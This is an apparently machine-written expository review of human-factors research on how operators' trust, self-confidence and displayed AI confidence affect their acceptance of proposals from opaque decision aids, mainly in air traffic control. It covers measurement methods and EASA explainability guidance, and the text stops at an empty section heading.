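# How operators' confidence in opaque AI decision aids affects whether they accept its proposals

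## Operators, opaque decision aids and what counts as acceptance

An AI decision aid proposes an action and leaves the decision to a trained operator, who is responsible for the task and can accept, change or reject the proposal. Air traffic controllers, power-grid operators, ship navigators and clinicians increasingly work with such aids. Many of these aids are opaque, meaning the operator cannot follow how they get from the input data to the proposal. Research on how operators respond to them belongs mainly to human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

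When two aircraft at the same altitude are on converging courses, a decision aid may detect that they will pass too close together and propose that one turn 15 degrees to the right. The controller has seconds to accept, adjust or reject the turn. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes a simulation in which 16 controllers took about five to six seconds on average to respond to such proposals. Human operators still carry the ultimate responsibility for safety in air traffic, as Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*.

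### What counts as accepting a proposal

In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden. The simulator showed a sector about 100 nautical miles across, in which one pair of aircraft would meet at a single point unless someone intervened. A software agent handled the routine traffic and proposed a new heading for one of the pair. The controllers could respond in up to five ways.

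| Response | What the controller does | If the proposal is a 15-degree right turn for aircraft A |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Executes the proposal as given | A turns 15 degrees right |
| Nudge | Keeps the aircraft and the direction, alters the heading slightly | A turns 20 degrees right |
| Adjust | Keeps the aircraft, turns it the other way | A turns left |
| Change | Keeps the aircraft, replaces the turn with a change of altitude | A climbs or descends |
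| Reject | Drops the proposal | The controller may move the other aircraft instead |

Acceptance in the strict sense means acting on a proposal as given, so only the top row qualifies. A controller who adds five degrees, as in the second row, has adopted nearly the whole plan, but this is not counted as acceptance under the strict definition. The options on the screen also affect what can be counted. Controllers in the Italian simulation had no reject button and could not move the other aircraft, so outright refusal could not appear in their data. Two studies can therefore report different acceptance rates for much the same behaviour.

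Some aids give the operator no proposal to accept. GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, presents evidence for and against a range of possible grid actions, and the operator picks one. An acceptance rate has no clear meaning for such a tool, and the concept fits best where a system makes a single proposal.

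Acceptance also differs from willingness to use, which is an operator's stated attitude towards having the system at work. A controller can say that an aid is welcome in the control room and still repeatedly override it. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of two interfaces for industrial decisions, measures only this attitude, by asking participants who had used an interface how willing they were to rely on it in later tasks. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. They describe trust as a broad impression of a system, and behaviour as something observed case by case in the advice that people adopt or reject.

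*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) uses an account from social psychology to explain why operators' trust in a system does not always match their use of it. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they do not, because a controller who trusts the aid and means to use it may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to depend on a system that they do not much trust. And a controller who had already decided on a 15-degree right turn will accept a proposal for the same turn without needing any confidence in the system. Researchers call this match between a proposal and what the particular operator would have done "conformance".

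### Three meanings of confidence

The literature uses "confidence" for three quantities that can vary independently. Confidence in the system, which most studies call trust, is the operator's belief that the system will give good proposals. Self-confidence is the operator's belief in their ability to do the task without the system. Displayed confidence is the system's stated probability that its proposal is right, such as "90 percent" printed beside a proposed turn.

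A controller with twenty years in the same sector may think the aid is excellent and still prefer their own solution. Westin treats this weighing of self-confidence against confidence in the aid as central to theories of automation use. In these theories, operators lean towards manual or automated control, whichever seems more reliable.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 American adults to plan four events, including a staff retreat and a camping trip. Before each plan, participants separately rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI on seven-point scales. They were more likely to request the AI's advice when they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. These opposite associations are hard to explain if the two ratings capture one underlying attitude, although event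 planning differs greatly from control-room work.

A smaller experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined whether people switched to an AI's answer after committing to their own. In the 206 trials where the two answers differed, the more confident participants were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch (odds ratio 0.58, where 1 would mean no association). The analysis controlled for whether the AI was right and whether the participant was. It was post hoc, and the trials came from only 27 people, so the direction of the effect deserves more weight than its size.

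In a randomised experiment, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves drifted towards the confidence that the AI displayed, and that this drift could persist after the AI was no longer involved. For most participants, it worsened the match between how sure they were and how often they were right. Adding a confidence percentage to a controller's screen may therefore change how the controller judges both the aid and their own competence.

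### What trust rests on

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to it. The controller is uncertain because they cannot know beforehand how the proposed turn will work out, and vulnerable because they bear the consequences. Trust matters only under these conditions, since a controller who could check every proposal completely and instantly would not need to rely on it.

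Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into three kinds. Performance is what the system does, including its record, predictability and competence at the task. A controller who has watched the aid resolve forty conflicts cleanly has grounds for trust based on performance. Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. A controller who learns that the aid sends aircraft A behind aircraft B because A is slower has grounds based on process. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether the current use is one they intended. If the aid was built for pairs of aircraft in cruise, a controller has only weak grounds based on purpose when five aircraft are converging around a storm.

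People infer an aid's method from a run of good results, or expect good results because the method makes sense to them. Trust tends to be robust when it rests on several grounds, but can collapse quickly when it rests on only one. A controller who knows only that the aid has never failed has little reason to trust it after the first failure. Lee and See take this argument about robustness from research on trust between people, so for machines it is closer to a well-motivated hypothesis than to a finding.

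### Compliance and reliance

When a decision aid that detects conflicts proposes nothing, it signals that no conflict exists. Research on alarms therefore separates compliance from reliance. Compliance means acting on an alert or recommendation, as when the controller executes the 15-degree turn. Reliance means taking no action or precautions while the system is silent, as when the controller stops scanning the rest of the sector because the aid has flagged nothing. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that these are two dimensions of trust in a warning system. Many writers on AI, including Raees and Papangelis, use "reliance" more loosely for any action taken on a system's advice, so it is easy to misread the two literatures when comparing them.

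An aid's alerts and its silences can differ greatly in how often they are right. Suppose an aid examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 100 are truly in conflict, and flags 95 percent of the conflicts and 5 percent of the harmless pairs. It then raises 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so about 16 percent of its alerts are right. It stays silent on the other 9,410 pairs, all but five of which are harmless. A sensible controller would rely on this aid's silence and doubt each of its alerts, and a single overall trust score could not express both judgements.

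### Accepting the wrong proposals and rejecting the right ones

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave two errors operators make with automation their usual names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead operators to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation. They said disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alert threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted in *A Framework of Automation Use* that research had found operators often made both errors.

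Over-acceptance is accepting a wrong proposal, and under-acceptance is rejecting a right one. Over-acceptance often occurs with automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue without checking it. Lee and See describe similar errors in how operators use whole automated systems. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

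An acceptance rate alone does not measure how often operators accept wrong proposals or reject right ones. If 90 of 100 proposals are right, a controller who accepts those 90 and rejects the other ten makes no mistakes. A controller who accepts all ten wrong proposals and only 80 of the right ones makes 20 mistakes. Both have an acceptance rate of 90 percent, the same as the system's reliability.

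In air traffic control, it is also hard to judge whether a controller should have accepted a proposal, because most conflicts have several safe solutions. Every proposal in Westin's simulations solved the conflict safely, and Westin deliberately left overreliance out of scope, so the experiments can show only under-acceptance. Even "under-acceptance" is an imprecise label, because a controller who rejected a safe proposal may have used an equally safe solution instead, with some extra time and effort.

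Calibration is how closely an operator's confidence in the system matches its reliability. Too much confidence can lead to misuse, and too little to disuse. Lee and See add that confidence should also rise and fall with the system's ability, which they call resolution, and should apply to particular functions and moments, which they call specificity. A controller might rightly trust the aid with two aircraft in clear weather and distrust it an hour later in a thunderstorm.

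Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, partly to catch what technical safeguards miss. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight produces an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A controller who has five seconds to judge an opaque proposal is close to that position.

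### Why learned systems are opaque

Older aids for resolving conflicts between aircraft generally ran on pre-defined rules, alert thresholds and deterministic predictions of each flight path. The Controller Resolution Assistant, a tool from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, drew on a library of controllers' own strategies and offered a ranked list of solutions. An engineer could trace any of its proposals to a stated strategy, and a designer could display the rules behind such aids on the screen. The aids were still not transparent in practice. Westin points out that a single optimised heading can hide the reasoning behind it, and controllers who tested the Eurocontrol tool sometimes doubted that its suggestion would solve the conflict.

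A learned model may contain no explicit rule that explains its proposals. Westin, Borst and colleagues trained a neural network on controllers' past solutions, 720 of them for the Italian simulation. The network's input is a 128-by-64-pixel image taken from a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and its output is one of sixteen labels. For example, the label "aircraft A, 11–15 degrees" covers a 15-degree right turn for aircraft A. The network computes the label through layers of arithmetic with weights learned in training, and these layers contain no stated reason for turning A rather than B.

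*Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025) contrasts deep networks with regression models and decision trees, whose workings a person can follow. A deep network often has so many nodes that nobody could make sense of them even if they could see every value. Engineers can add transparency, which is any information that shows the operator what the system is doing, why, or how certain its output is. They can also generate an explanation, which gives reasons for a particular proposal. A common technique marks the pixels that most influenced the output, but this doesn't show the controller why a proposed turn should be 15 degrees rather than 20.

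In Lee and See's terms, an opaque aid hides most of the direct evidence about its process, but the controller can still observe its performance and learn its purpose.

### Where the views part

There are four views on how to respond. The first is that explanations earn operators' confidence by letting them see some of the process. The second is that proposals should match the operator's own way of working, so that they need less explanation. The third is that confidence comes from proven performance and experience with the system, whether or not anyone can see inside it. The fourth is that the goal should be for operators to accept the right proposals and refuse the wrong ones, rather than to accept more of them. The disagreement is over whether confidence predicts what operators accept, whether transparency helps them accept the right proposals, and whether laboratory findings hold for professionals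 at work.

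## How confidence and acceptance are measured

Confidence in a system is an attitude, and acceptance is a behaviour. Researchers have to measure them separately to find out how far confidence affects acceptance, but they often don't. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites several papers that use operators' agreement with an aid as a measure of their trust in it. Such a study cannot detect a difference between trust and acceptance. Better measures are readily available. A 2021 review that Patton cites found more than 30 measures of trust, some using questionnaires, some behaviour and some physiological signals.

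### The Jian scale

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) quotes an estimate that 89 percent of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most common one in 2000, for automated systems in general. Respondents rate its twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable".

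A controller would typically fill in the questionnaire once, after a simulation run, so the score covers the aid in general. It cannot show that the controller believed the turn proposed for one aircraft but doubted the climb proposed ten minutes later for another.

The scale is popular, but it is partly unclear how it was developed. Jian and colleagues gathered words that people associate with trust and distrust, then had participants rate how closely each word related to trust and how similar pairs of words were. The published scale, however, consists of statements. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, could not establish how the words became statements or whether anyone had tested the statements. According to their entry on the scale, *Trust in Automation* (2025), it meets six of thirteen good practices in scale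 development, or 46 percent. The practices it misses include defining trust. A later questionnaire defines what it measures and scores 62 percent in the database's entry *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025).

Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) also criticised the scale's wording. In *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review for Eurocontrol on air traffic management (ATM), they called the scale "rather emotive" and feared that words such as "deceptive" would create suspicion in controllers who had none. However, *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, a 2019 conference paper, found that the scale skews towards positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. A constant skew does little harm when a researcher compares two versions of an aid on the same scale, but it matters more when someone treats a score of 5 out of 7 as proof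 that operators trust a system.

Later validation studies are more favourable in one respect, since they show that scores respond to how well a system behaves. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 American adults two short videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and failed badly in the other, with the car seeming not to slow for a pedestrian or the chatbot stating that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it performed well and 2.00 when it failed. For the car, the averages were 4.10 and 2.06. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports the same pattern for written scenarios about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant, a medical app and a flight-booking service.

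These experiments used large differences in reliability. They did not require participants to notice a change as small as 90 to 95 percent, which a software update might make to a controller's aid. The participants also did not use the systems or bear any consequences, although the standard definition of trust requires that a person be vulnerable to the outcome.

### Whether trust and distrust are one dimension

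Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension because ratings of the two had an almost perfect negative correlation (−.95 to −.96). Researchers who accept this assumption reverse the five distrust ratings and average all twelve. Scharowski and colleagues tested the assumption with confirmatory factor analysis, which measures how well a proposed structure reproduces the correlations in the data. A single dimension fitted poorly, and two dimensions fitted better. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70, which is strong but well short of perfect.

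The evidence for the two-dimensional model is mixed. The model scored .103 on one common index of misfit, above the usual threshold of .06 for a good fit. However, positive feelings while watching the videos correlated at .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust, which supports the model. If distrust were simply the reverse of trust, the two correlations should be about equal in size.

The two clusters could also come from the wording of the statements. All the distrust statements are worded negatively and all the trust statements positively, and people sometimes skim or misread negative statements, which alone can split the answers into two groups. Scharowski and colleagues accept that wording could account for their result, and *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, which also found two correlated factors, leaves the same possibility open. In its first study, the statement "I am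 wary of the system" belonged about equally to both factors. This is plausible, since a person can be wary of a machine they consider dependable. Separating the explanations would require negatively worded trust statements and positively worded distrust statements, and the Jian scale has neither.

Combining trust and distrust into one score can hide differences between operators. Suppose an experienced controller trusts the conflict aid with pairs of aircraft in cruise but distrusts it near storms, and so rates every trust and distrust statement 6. A newcomer with no basis for either opinion rates every statement 2. With the distrust items reversed, the experienced controller averages 4.3 and the newcomer 3.7. Both averages are near the middle of the scale, although only the experienced controller knows the aid well. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust as separate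 scores. This is sensible even if the split between them turns out to come from the wording of the items, because readers can combine two published scores but cannot recover them from a published average. Asking about cruise and storms separately would be better still.

Newer scales divide trust into more components, but most were designed for the general public. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) has separate factors for affective trust, competence trust, perceived risk, and benevolence and integrity. Its trust scores correlate with how often people use generative AI (.44) and with their self-reported tendency to become addicted to it (.38), which suggests that its users are very different from control-room operators. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) validated a scale with three subscales on 934 members of the public, using one wave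 of 455 people to find the structure and a second wave of 479 to test it. This procedure is more careful than the one behind the Jian scale, but it leaves open whether the questions would suit a grid operator judging a switching plan.

### Short scales and single ratings

Twelve statements are too many to put to a controller every few minutes, so *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a short form with only three of them, covering how confident people are in the system, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. In two further experiments, with 182 and 180 people, the short form distinguished good systems from bad ones and predicted people's stated intention to follow the AI about as well as the full scale did. All three statements express trust, so the short form cannot measure distrust separately. The paper leaves for later research whether either version predicts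 what people actually do, rather than what they say they intend to do.

The shortest measure of confidence is a single rating. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had operators of a simulated plant answer questions such as "Overall, how much do you trust the system?" on a ten-point scale after each trial. Repeated ratings can track confidence as it falls after an error and recovers, which a questionnaire at the end of the day cannot. But if a controller rates the aid 8 in the morning and 6 after lunch, the researcher has no second question to help determine whether trust fell or the controller read the question differently.

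Many researchers write their own questions. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) did so for 21 experienced and trainee controllers in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*. They merged two questions, one about wanting to use the tool in future and one about liking its interface, into a single index of willingness to use because the answers correlated at .76. But a controller may like a display and still not want it at work, and the merged index can't show this. Home-made questions also make studies hard to compare, because two teams that disagree about whether an explanation raised trust may have asked different things. Even researchers who start from an established scale tend to edit it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do, and few then check that the edited version still works.

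### Questionnaires for air traffic controllers

Eurocontrol took up the problem in 2000 with a project called SHAPE (Solutions for Human-Automation Partnerships in European ATM). Kelly and colleagues reviewed the available scales for the project and preferred one by Madsen and Gregor, which has 25 statements in five groups: reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. One faith item describes a situation close to that of an operator with an opaque aid: "When the system gives unusual advice I am confident that the advice is correct."

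The understandability items, such as "It is easy to follow what the system does," complicate research on transparency. An explanation that makes the system easier to follow will raise the ratings on these items, and so the total trust score, even if the operator's belief in the quality of the proposals has not changed. A study that reports only the total would then overstate how much explanations raise trust, because the questionnaire counts understandability as part of trust. Researchers who test transparency need to report these items separately or leave them out.

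The project later produced its own instrument, the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI). EUROCONTROL's *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a companion volume on measures, describes how SATI's developers built, evaluated and validated it. EUROCONTROL revised the SHAPE questionnaires in 2007 to make them easier to use and improve their statistical properties. SATI does not seem to have settled how to measure trust in air traffic management. More than a decade after its release, *Adapting a Human–Automation Trust Scale to an Air Traffic Management Environment* still described the field as lacking a validated standard for trust, and so modified the Jian scale for controllers.

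Controllers may also not think about trust in the way rating scales assume. Kelly and colleagues reported anecdotal evidence from simulations that controllers have varying levels of confidence in their equipment but treat trust as all or nothing, using a tool only when their confidence is above a threshold set by experience. If so, a controller whose threshold is 4 may begin to use an aid when confidence rises from 3.5 to 4.5, but will behave no differently when it rises from 5 to 6. A weak correlation between ratings and acceptance, such as the average of .15 that Patton calculated across published studies, would then be partly due to the rating scale.

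### What operators do with a proposal

The crudest behavioural measure is whether the controller has switched the tool on. Kelly and colleagues explain that this misleads in both directions, because a controller may trust the tool but leave it off, believing they can do better, or leave it on and ignore it. Counting responses to individual proposals is better, and for alerting systems researchers need to count responses to alerts and to silence separately. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, describes an experiment that shows why. Some participants used an aid that was always right, and others used one that was right 70 percent of the time and tended towards either false alarms or missed events. Both kinds of error lowered trust scores to a similar degree, so a designer could not have told from the questionnaire alone which problem to fix. But false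 alarms did more to reduce compliance with alerts, while misses did more to reduce reliance on silence.

A plain count of accepted and rejected proposals also discards much of what the operator did. The five-way response that Westin, Borst and colleagues used with controllers (accept, nudge, adjust, change, reject) records more detail. Suppose a controller receives 100 proposals and accepts 50, nudges 25, adjusts 10, changes 10 and rejects 5. The strict acceptance rate is 50 percent, but the controller kept the proposed aircraft in 95 cases, and both the aircraft and the direction of turn in 75. Of the 50 proposals not accepted outright, 45 differed only in details of the manoeuvre, including 25 that differed only in how sharply to turn. A controller who accepted 50 and rejected 50 would have the same strict acceptance rate but would disagree with the aid much more.

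Turning the five responses into a single score is harder. A nudge is clearly closer to acceptance than a rejection is, but it is unclear whether turning left instead of right departs further from the proposal than climbing does. Coding the responses from 1 to 5 and averaging them requires assuming an answer, which can be avoided by reporting the share of each response instead.

Kelly and colleagues list another graded instrument, the Controller Acceptance Rating Scale, which researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration developed in 1995 from an older scale for test pilots. Controllers use it to rate a system, so despite its name, it measures something closer to willingness to use the system than acceptance as a behaviour.

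Response time is easy to record, and Kelly and colleagues suggested that a quick response to a detected conflict might indicate trust. But a controller who accepts a 15-degree turn after two seconds may be confident in the aid, may have already planned the same turn, or may have six other aircraft waiting. Slow responses are just as ambiguous, since the controller may be checking the proposal or talking to a pilot. Response times are more useful when the experimenter holds traffic constant and knows what the controller would have done without the aid.

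Measures based on a change of mind are meant to show what the operator would have done without the aid. The operator first records their own solution, then sees the proposal, then makes a final decision. The switch ratio is the share of disagreements in which the operator switches to the system's answer. For example, two controllers might each end up with the aid's solution in 80 of 100 cases. The first had already chosen that solution in 60 cases and switched to it in 20 of the other 40, a ratio of 50 percent. The second had already chosen it in 78 cases and switched in 2 of the other 22, a ratio of 9 percent. Their acceptance rates are identical, but the aid changed far more of the first controller's decisions.

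When solutions are numbers, researchers can also measure partial movement toward the proposal. If a controller first chooses a 10-degree turn, sees a proposal of 20 degrees and settles on 16, they have moved six tenths of the way. This fraction is called the weight of advice. All these measures require the controller to work out and enter a solution first, which changes the real task of judging a proposal within seconds. Committing to an answer may also make people reluctant to abandon it, so a low switch ratio in the laboratory may understate how readily the same people would follow the aid at work.

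### Two operators with the same acceptance rate

None of the measures described so far accounts for whether the proposals should have been accepted. Suppose an aid makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are right, and two operators each accept 80. Operator A accepts 80 of the right ones and none of the wrong ones, while Operator B accepts 70 of the right ones and all ten of the wrong ones.

| Measure | Operator A | Operator B |
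|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Share of right proposals accepted | 80 of 90 (89%) | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| Share of wrong proposals accepted | 0 of 10 (0%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Share of accepted proposals that were right | 80 of 80 (100%) | 70 of 80 (88%) |
| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

A and B have the same acceptance rate but differ in every other row, and some rows show the problem more clearly than others. The fourth row makes B look slightly less careful than A, but the third shows that B accepted every wrong proposal the system made. All 20 proposals that B refused were correct, so B would have done better to accept everything, which would have given 90 correct decisions and the same ten errors.

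A trust questionnaire might not distinguish the two operators, because both could rate the aid 5 out of 7. Both could also correctly say that it is right about 90 percent of the time, so their confidence would be well calibrated in the ordinary sense. A rating of each proposal would be more informative, because A's confidence should drop on the ten wrong ones. The five-way response would add detail about the refusals. If A's ten refusals of right proposals were five-degree nudges, for example, A lost almost nothing by them. Response times and eye movements could help explain the difference between the operators, but only if the researcher sorts the data by whether the proposal was right. The sorted data might show, for instance, that A spent longer on the wrong proposals and B did not.

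To judge whether operators accepted the right proposals, researchers need an agreed way to tell which proposals were right. Radiology studies can often use biopsy results. In air traffic control, many different turns would be safe, so experimenters usually have to deliberately include proposals that are clearly unsafe.

Measuring how often an operator accepts wrong proposals also requires the aid to make enough errors. If an operator accepts three of ten wrong proposals, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent, which is nearly useless for judging an individual. An aid that is right 99 percent of the time would produce only about one error in 100 proposals. Experimenters therefore use aids that err much more often than real ones. Yamani describes the error rates in earlier experiments, about 30 percent, as unrealistically high. People who see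 an error in every third or fourth case have good reason to stay alert, so these experiments may underestimate how often operators would accept a wrong proposal from an aid that is nearly always right.

### Where operators look

Eye tracking runs continuously and requires no input from the operator. Researchers use it to measure trust because they expect a controller who trusts the conflict aid to spend less time looking at the traffic it monitors. Patton averaged the published correlations between trust and this kind of monitoring and obtained −.14, or −.31 with one study left out. Both averages are negative, meaning that people who trusted an aid more tended to monitor it less.

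The omitted study found the opposite, a correlation of .35 between trust and looking at additional information. Its participants had to click to reveal the information, and Patton argued that clicking and then working through new data takes much more effort than a glance. The argument is reasonable, but excluding the study more than doubles the result. The result also comes from only three correlations in two experiments, one with 35 people and one with six. Two of the correlations come from the same 35 people, with trust measured in different ways. Weighting the correlations by the number of participants gives about −.27. Even at −.31, trust would account for less than a tenth of the variation in monitoring.

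*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments in which people monitored an automated system. People who trusted the system's performance more looked at the monitoring task less. Trust based on how the system worked, or on what its designers intended, showed no such relationship. This makes sense if people look in order to check results. It also means gaze is a poor measure for studying explanations, which are supposed to affect the operator's understanding of how the system works.

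A later experiment by Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), reported in *Automation to Autonomy*, followed 75 people through three sessions with a signalling system that was 70 percent reliable. Over the sessions, participants came to trust the system's performance more and looked less at the task it was monitoring. The researchers suggest that repeated exposure can help operators match their trust to what the system can do. Both trends would also appear if people were becoming complacent about the system's errors, or if practice had taught them to take in the display at a glance. Researchers cannot tell from gaze data alone which explanation is right. Operators who look less at a reliable aid may be managing their attention well, and a controller who stares at a proposal may be suspicious, puzzled or just interested.

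Patton also points out that researchers use eye movements inconsistently, some to measure trust and others to measure dependence on the system. A correlation between trust and acceptance means little if gaze is the measure of both.

### An acceptance index from brain activity

Cartocci and colleagues tried to measure acceptance without asking about it, using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. Participants wore a headset with eight electrodes. The index is a subtraction:

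acceptance index = alpha power over the right frontal area − alpha power over the left frontal area

Alpha is a brain rhythm of roughly ten cycles per second. The researchers set the band for each person from two cycles per second below that person's peak to two above. Alpha power tends to fall as the underlying brain area becomes more active, so a higher score indicates relatively more activity on the left. The measure is based on a theory of motivation in which the left frontal area supports approach, or movement towards something attractive, and the right supports withdrawal from something unpleasant. Under this theory, a controller with a high score is drawn towards what is on the screen.

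Treating the index as a measure of acceptance assumes that it reliably reflects approach in a busy person at a radar display, that attraction to the display means approval of the tool, and that approval leads the controller to accept the particular turn. The last assumption is the weakest. A controller can find a display appealing and still refuse an unsafe heading, or reluctantly accept a proposal because there is no time to think of another. Other researchers have used the index to study reactions to public service announcements and art, where the reaction itself is the object of interest, but an operator's decision about an aircraft depends on much more than whether the screen attracts them.

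When Cartocci and colleagues compared aids with and without an explanatory heatmap, the difference in the index was not statistically significant (p = .070). They compared the index with questionnaires and interviews, but not with the number of proposals accepted, so we cannot tell from the study whether controllers with higher scores accept more proposals. Until someone makes that comparison, "approach index" would be a more accurate name for the index.

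### What a current protocol collects

The evaluation plan for AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, is one example of how researchers now combine these measures. It comprises 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report for the year to September 2025 on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal. Many of the indicators concern the AI itself, such as its reliability, efficiency and recovery after a disturbance. Others concern the people using it, with procedures for assessing their workload, trust and experience of the system. Further human-centred measures cover how operators and the AI learn from each other, how much autonomy operators keep and the long-term effects.

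The tests run in simulators for each field: Grid2Op for electricity, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. Software agents introduce simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures. Their stated purpose is to test the AI's robustness, but they could also help researchers study acceptance, because a disturbed system is more likely to make proposals that an operator should refuse. Operators work through an interface called InteractiveAI. Bessa, the project's coordinator, says in the presentation *AINETUS* that it displays risk notifications, a history of events and AI suggestions that operators can adopt. If the project logs each suggestion, whether it was sound and how the operator responded, it can fill in a table like the one for operators A and B and add each operator's trust ratings alongside.

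That would be valuable because few studies outside aviation have all three kinds of data from working professionals. The project's partners planned to integrate the software components at RTE, the French transmission system operator, in April 2026, and the project runs until March 2027. The progress report and Bessa's presentation describe the tools and the test plan but contain no results from operators.

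## The view that explanation earns operators' confidence

An air traffic controller who tells an aircraft to turn is responsible for the result. If two aircraft then pass too close together, investigators will ask the controller for a reason, and it will not be enough to reply that the system proposed the turn. An opaque aid leaves the controller with little else to say. Even if 98 of every 100 turns it proposes are good, the controller cannot tell from that record whether the current proposal is one of the other two. The controller can find out by solving the conflict unaided, but then the aid has saved no work. Otherwise the controller must accept the proposal on faith or refuse it, and people who take their responsibility seriously will often refuse. An explanation helps if the controller can check it in less time than it takes to solve the conflict from scratch.

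The argument is stronger for unusual traffic. Most of an aid's record comes from ordinary conflicts that controllers could easily have solved themselves. They need help most when, say, five aircraft converge around a storm, and a learned system's training data may contain few such cases. Past success is therefore weak evidence that the aid will handle them well, but an explanation could reveal that it has not accounted for the storm.

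Supporters of this view differ in how strongly they state it. Cartocci and colleagues, whose brain-activity index the previous section described, call explainability "crucial for establishing user trust". Kairós Aeroespacial makes a cockpit assistant that helps flight crews compare options. The company insists that the pilot remains the decision-maker and says it designed the software so that crews can trace its reasoning, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), it treats explainability as one of several contributors to trust, alongside the user's experience with the system and the system's predictability and reliability.

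### What the European regulator asks for

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need to understand how the model works, from controllers and pilots, who need information they can use during the task. EASA calls this second kind operational explainability.

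EASA argues that as systems take over more of the decision, users know less about the logic behind it, which can make them work less well with the system and trust it less. The user is still accountable, so EASA expects explanations from systems at Level 1B and above. Level 1B is its term for systems that help a person choose an action, which includes an aid that proposes a turn for the controller to carry out.

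EASA's most important requirement is that an explanation be relevant, which it is only if the recipient can use it to assess whether the decision was appropriate. The purpose of an explanation is therefore to let the recipient check the decision, and higher trust is at most a by-product. EASA acknowledges that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not increase the user's trust.

Other requirements cover how much detail to give and when. Novices may need more detail than experts, and users who distrust a system may want more than those who already trust it. Users should be able to ask for further explanation and, where the system allows customisation, set the level of detail. In time-critical situations, EASA sees no benefit in explaining proposals in real time. It counts what users learn in training as "latent explainability", which they can later use to work out why the system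 has proposed something. A controller who spends five or six seconds on a proposal may therefore need to get much of the explanation in training. That weakens the argument from responsibility, because the controller would be using a general understanding of the aid to check the proposal, without being given reasons for the particular turn.

None of this is binding yet. Issue 02 is still the latest final version of the concept paper. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no user present. Comments closed on 12 August. The draft keeps the distinction between operational and development explainability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of its opening chapters. A separate regulatory proposal from November 2025 sets out detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan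 reports that comments on that proposal closed in March 2026, that EASA had not yet responded to them in September, and that a second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation.

European certification rules already cover how designers should lay out a flight deck to prevent crew errors, but Issue 02 finds no equivalent human-factors requirements for air traffic equipment. Rules on explanation in air traffic control therefore have no existing requirements to build on. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) warned that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

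### What an interface can show

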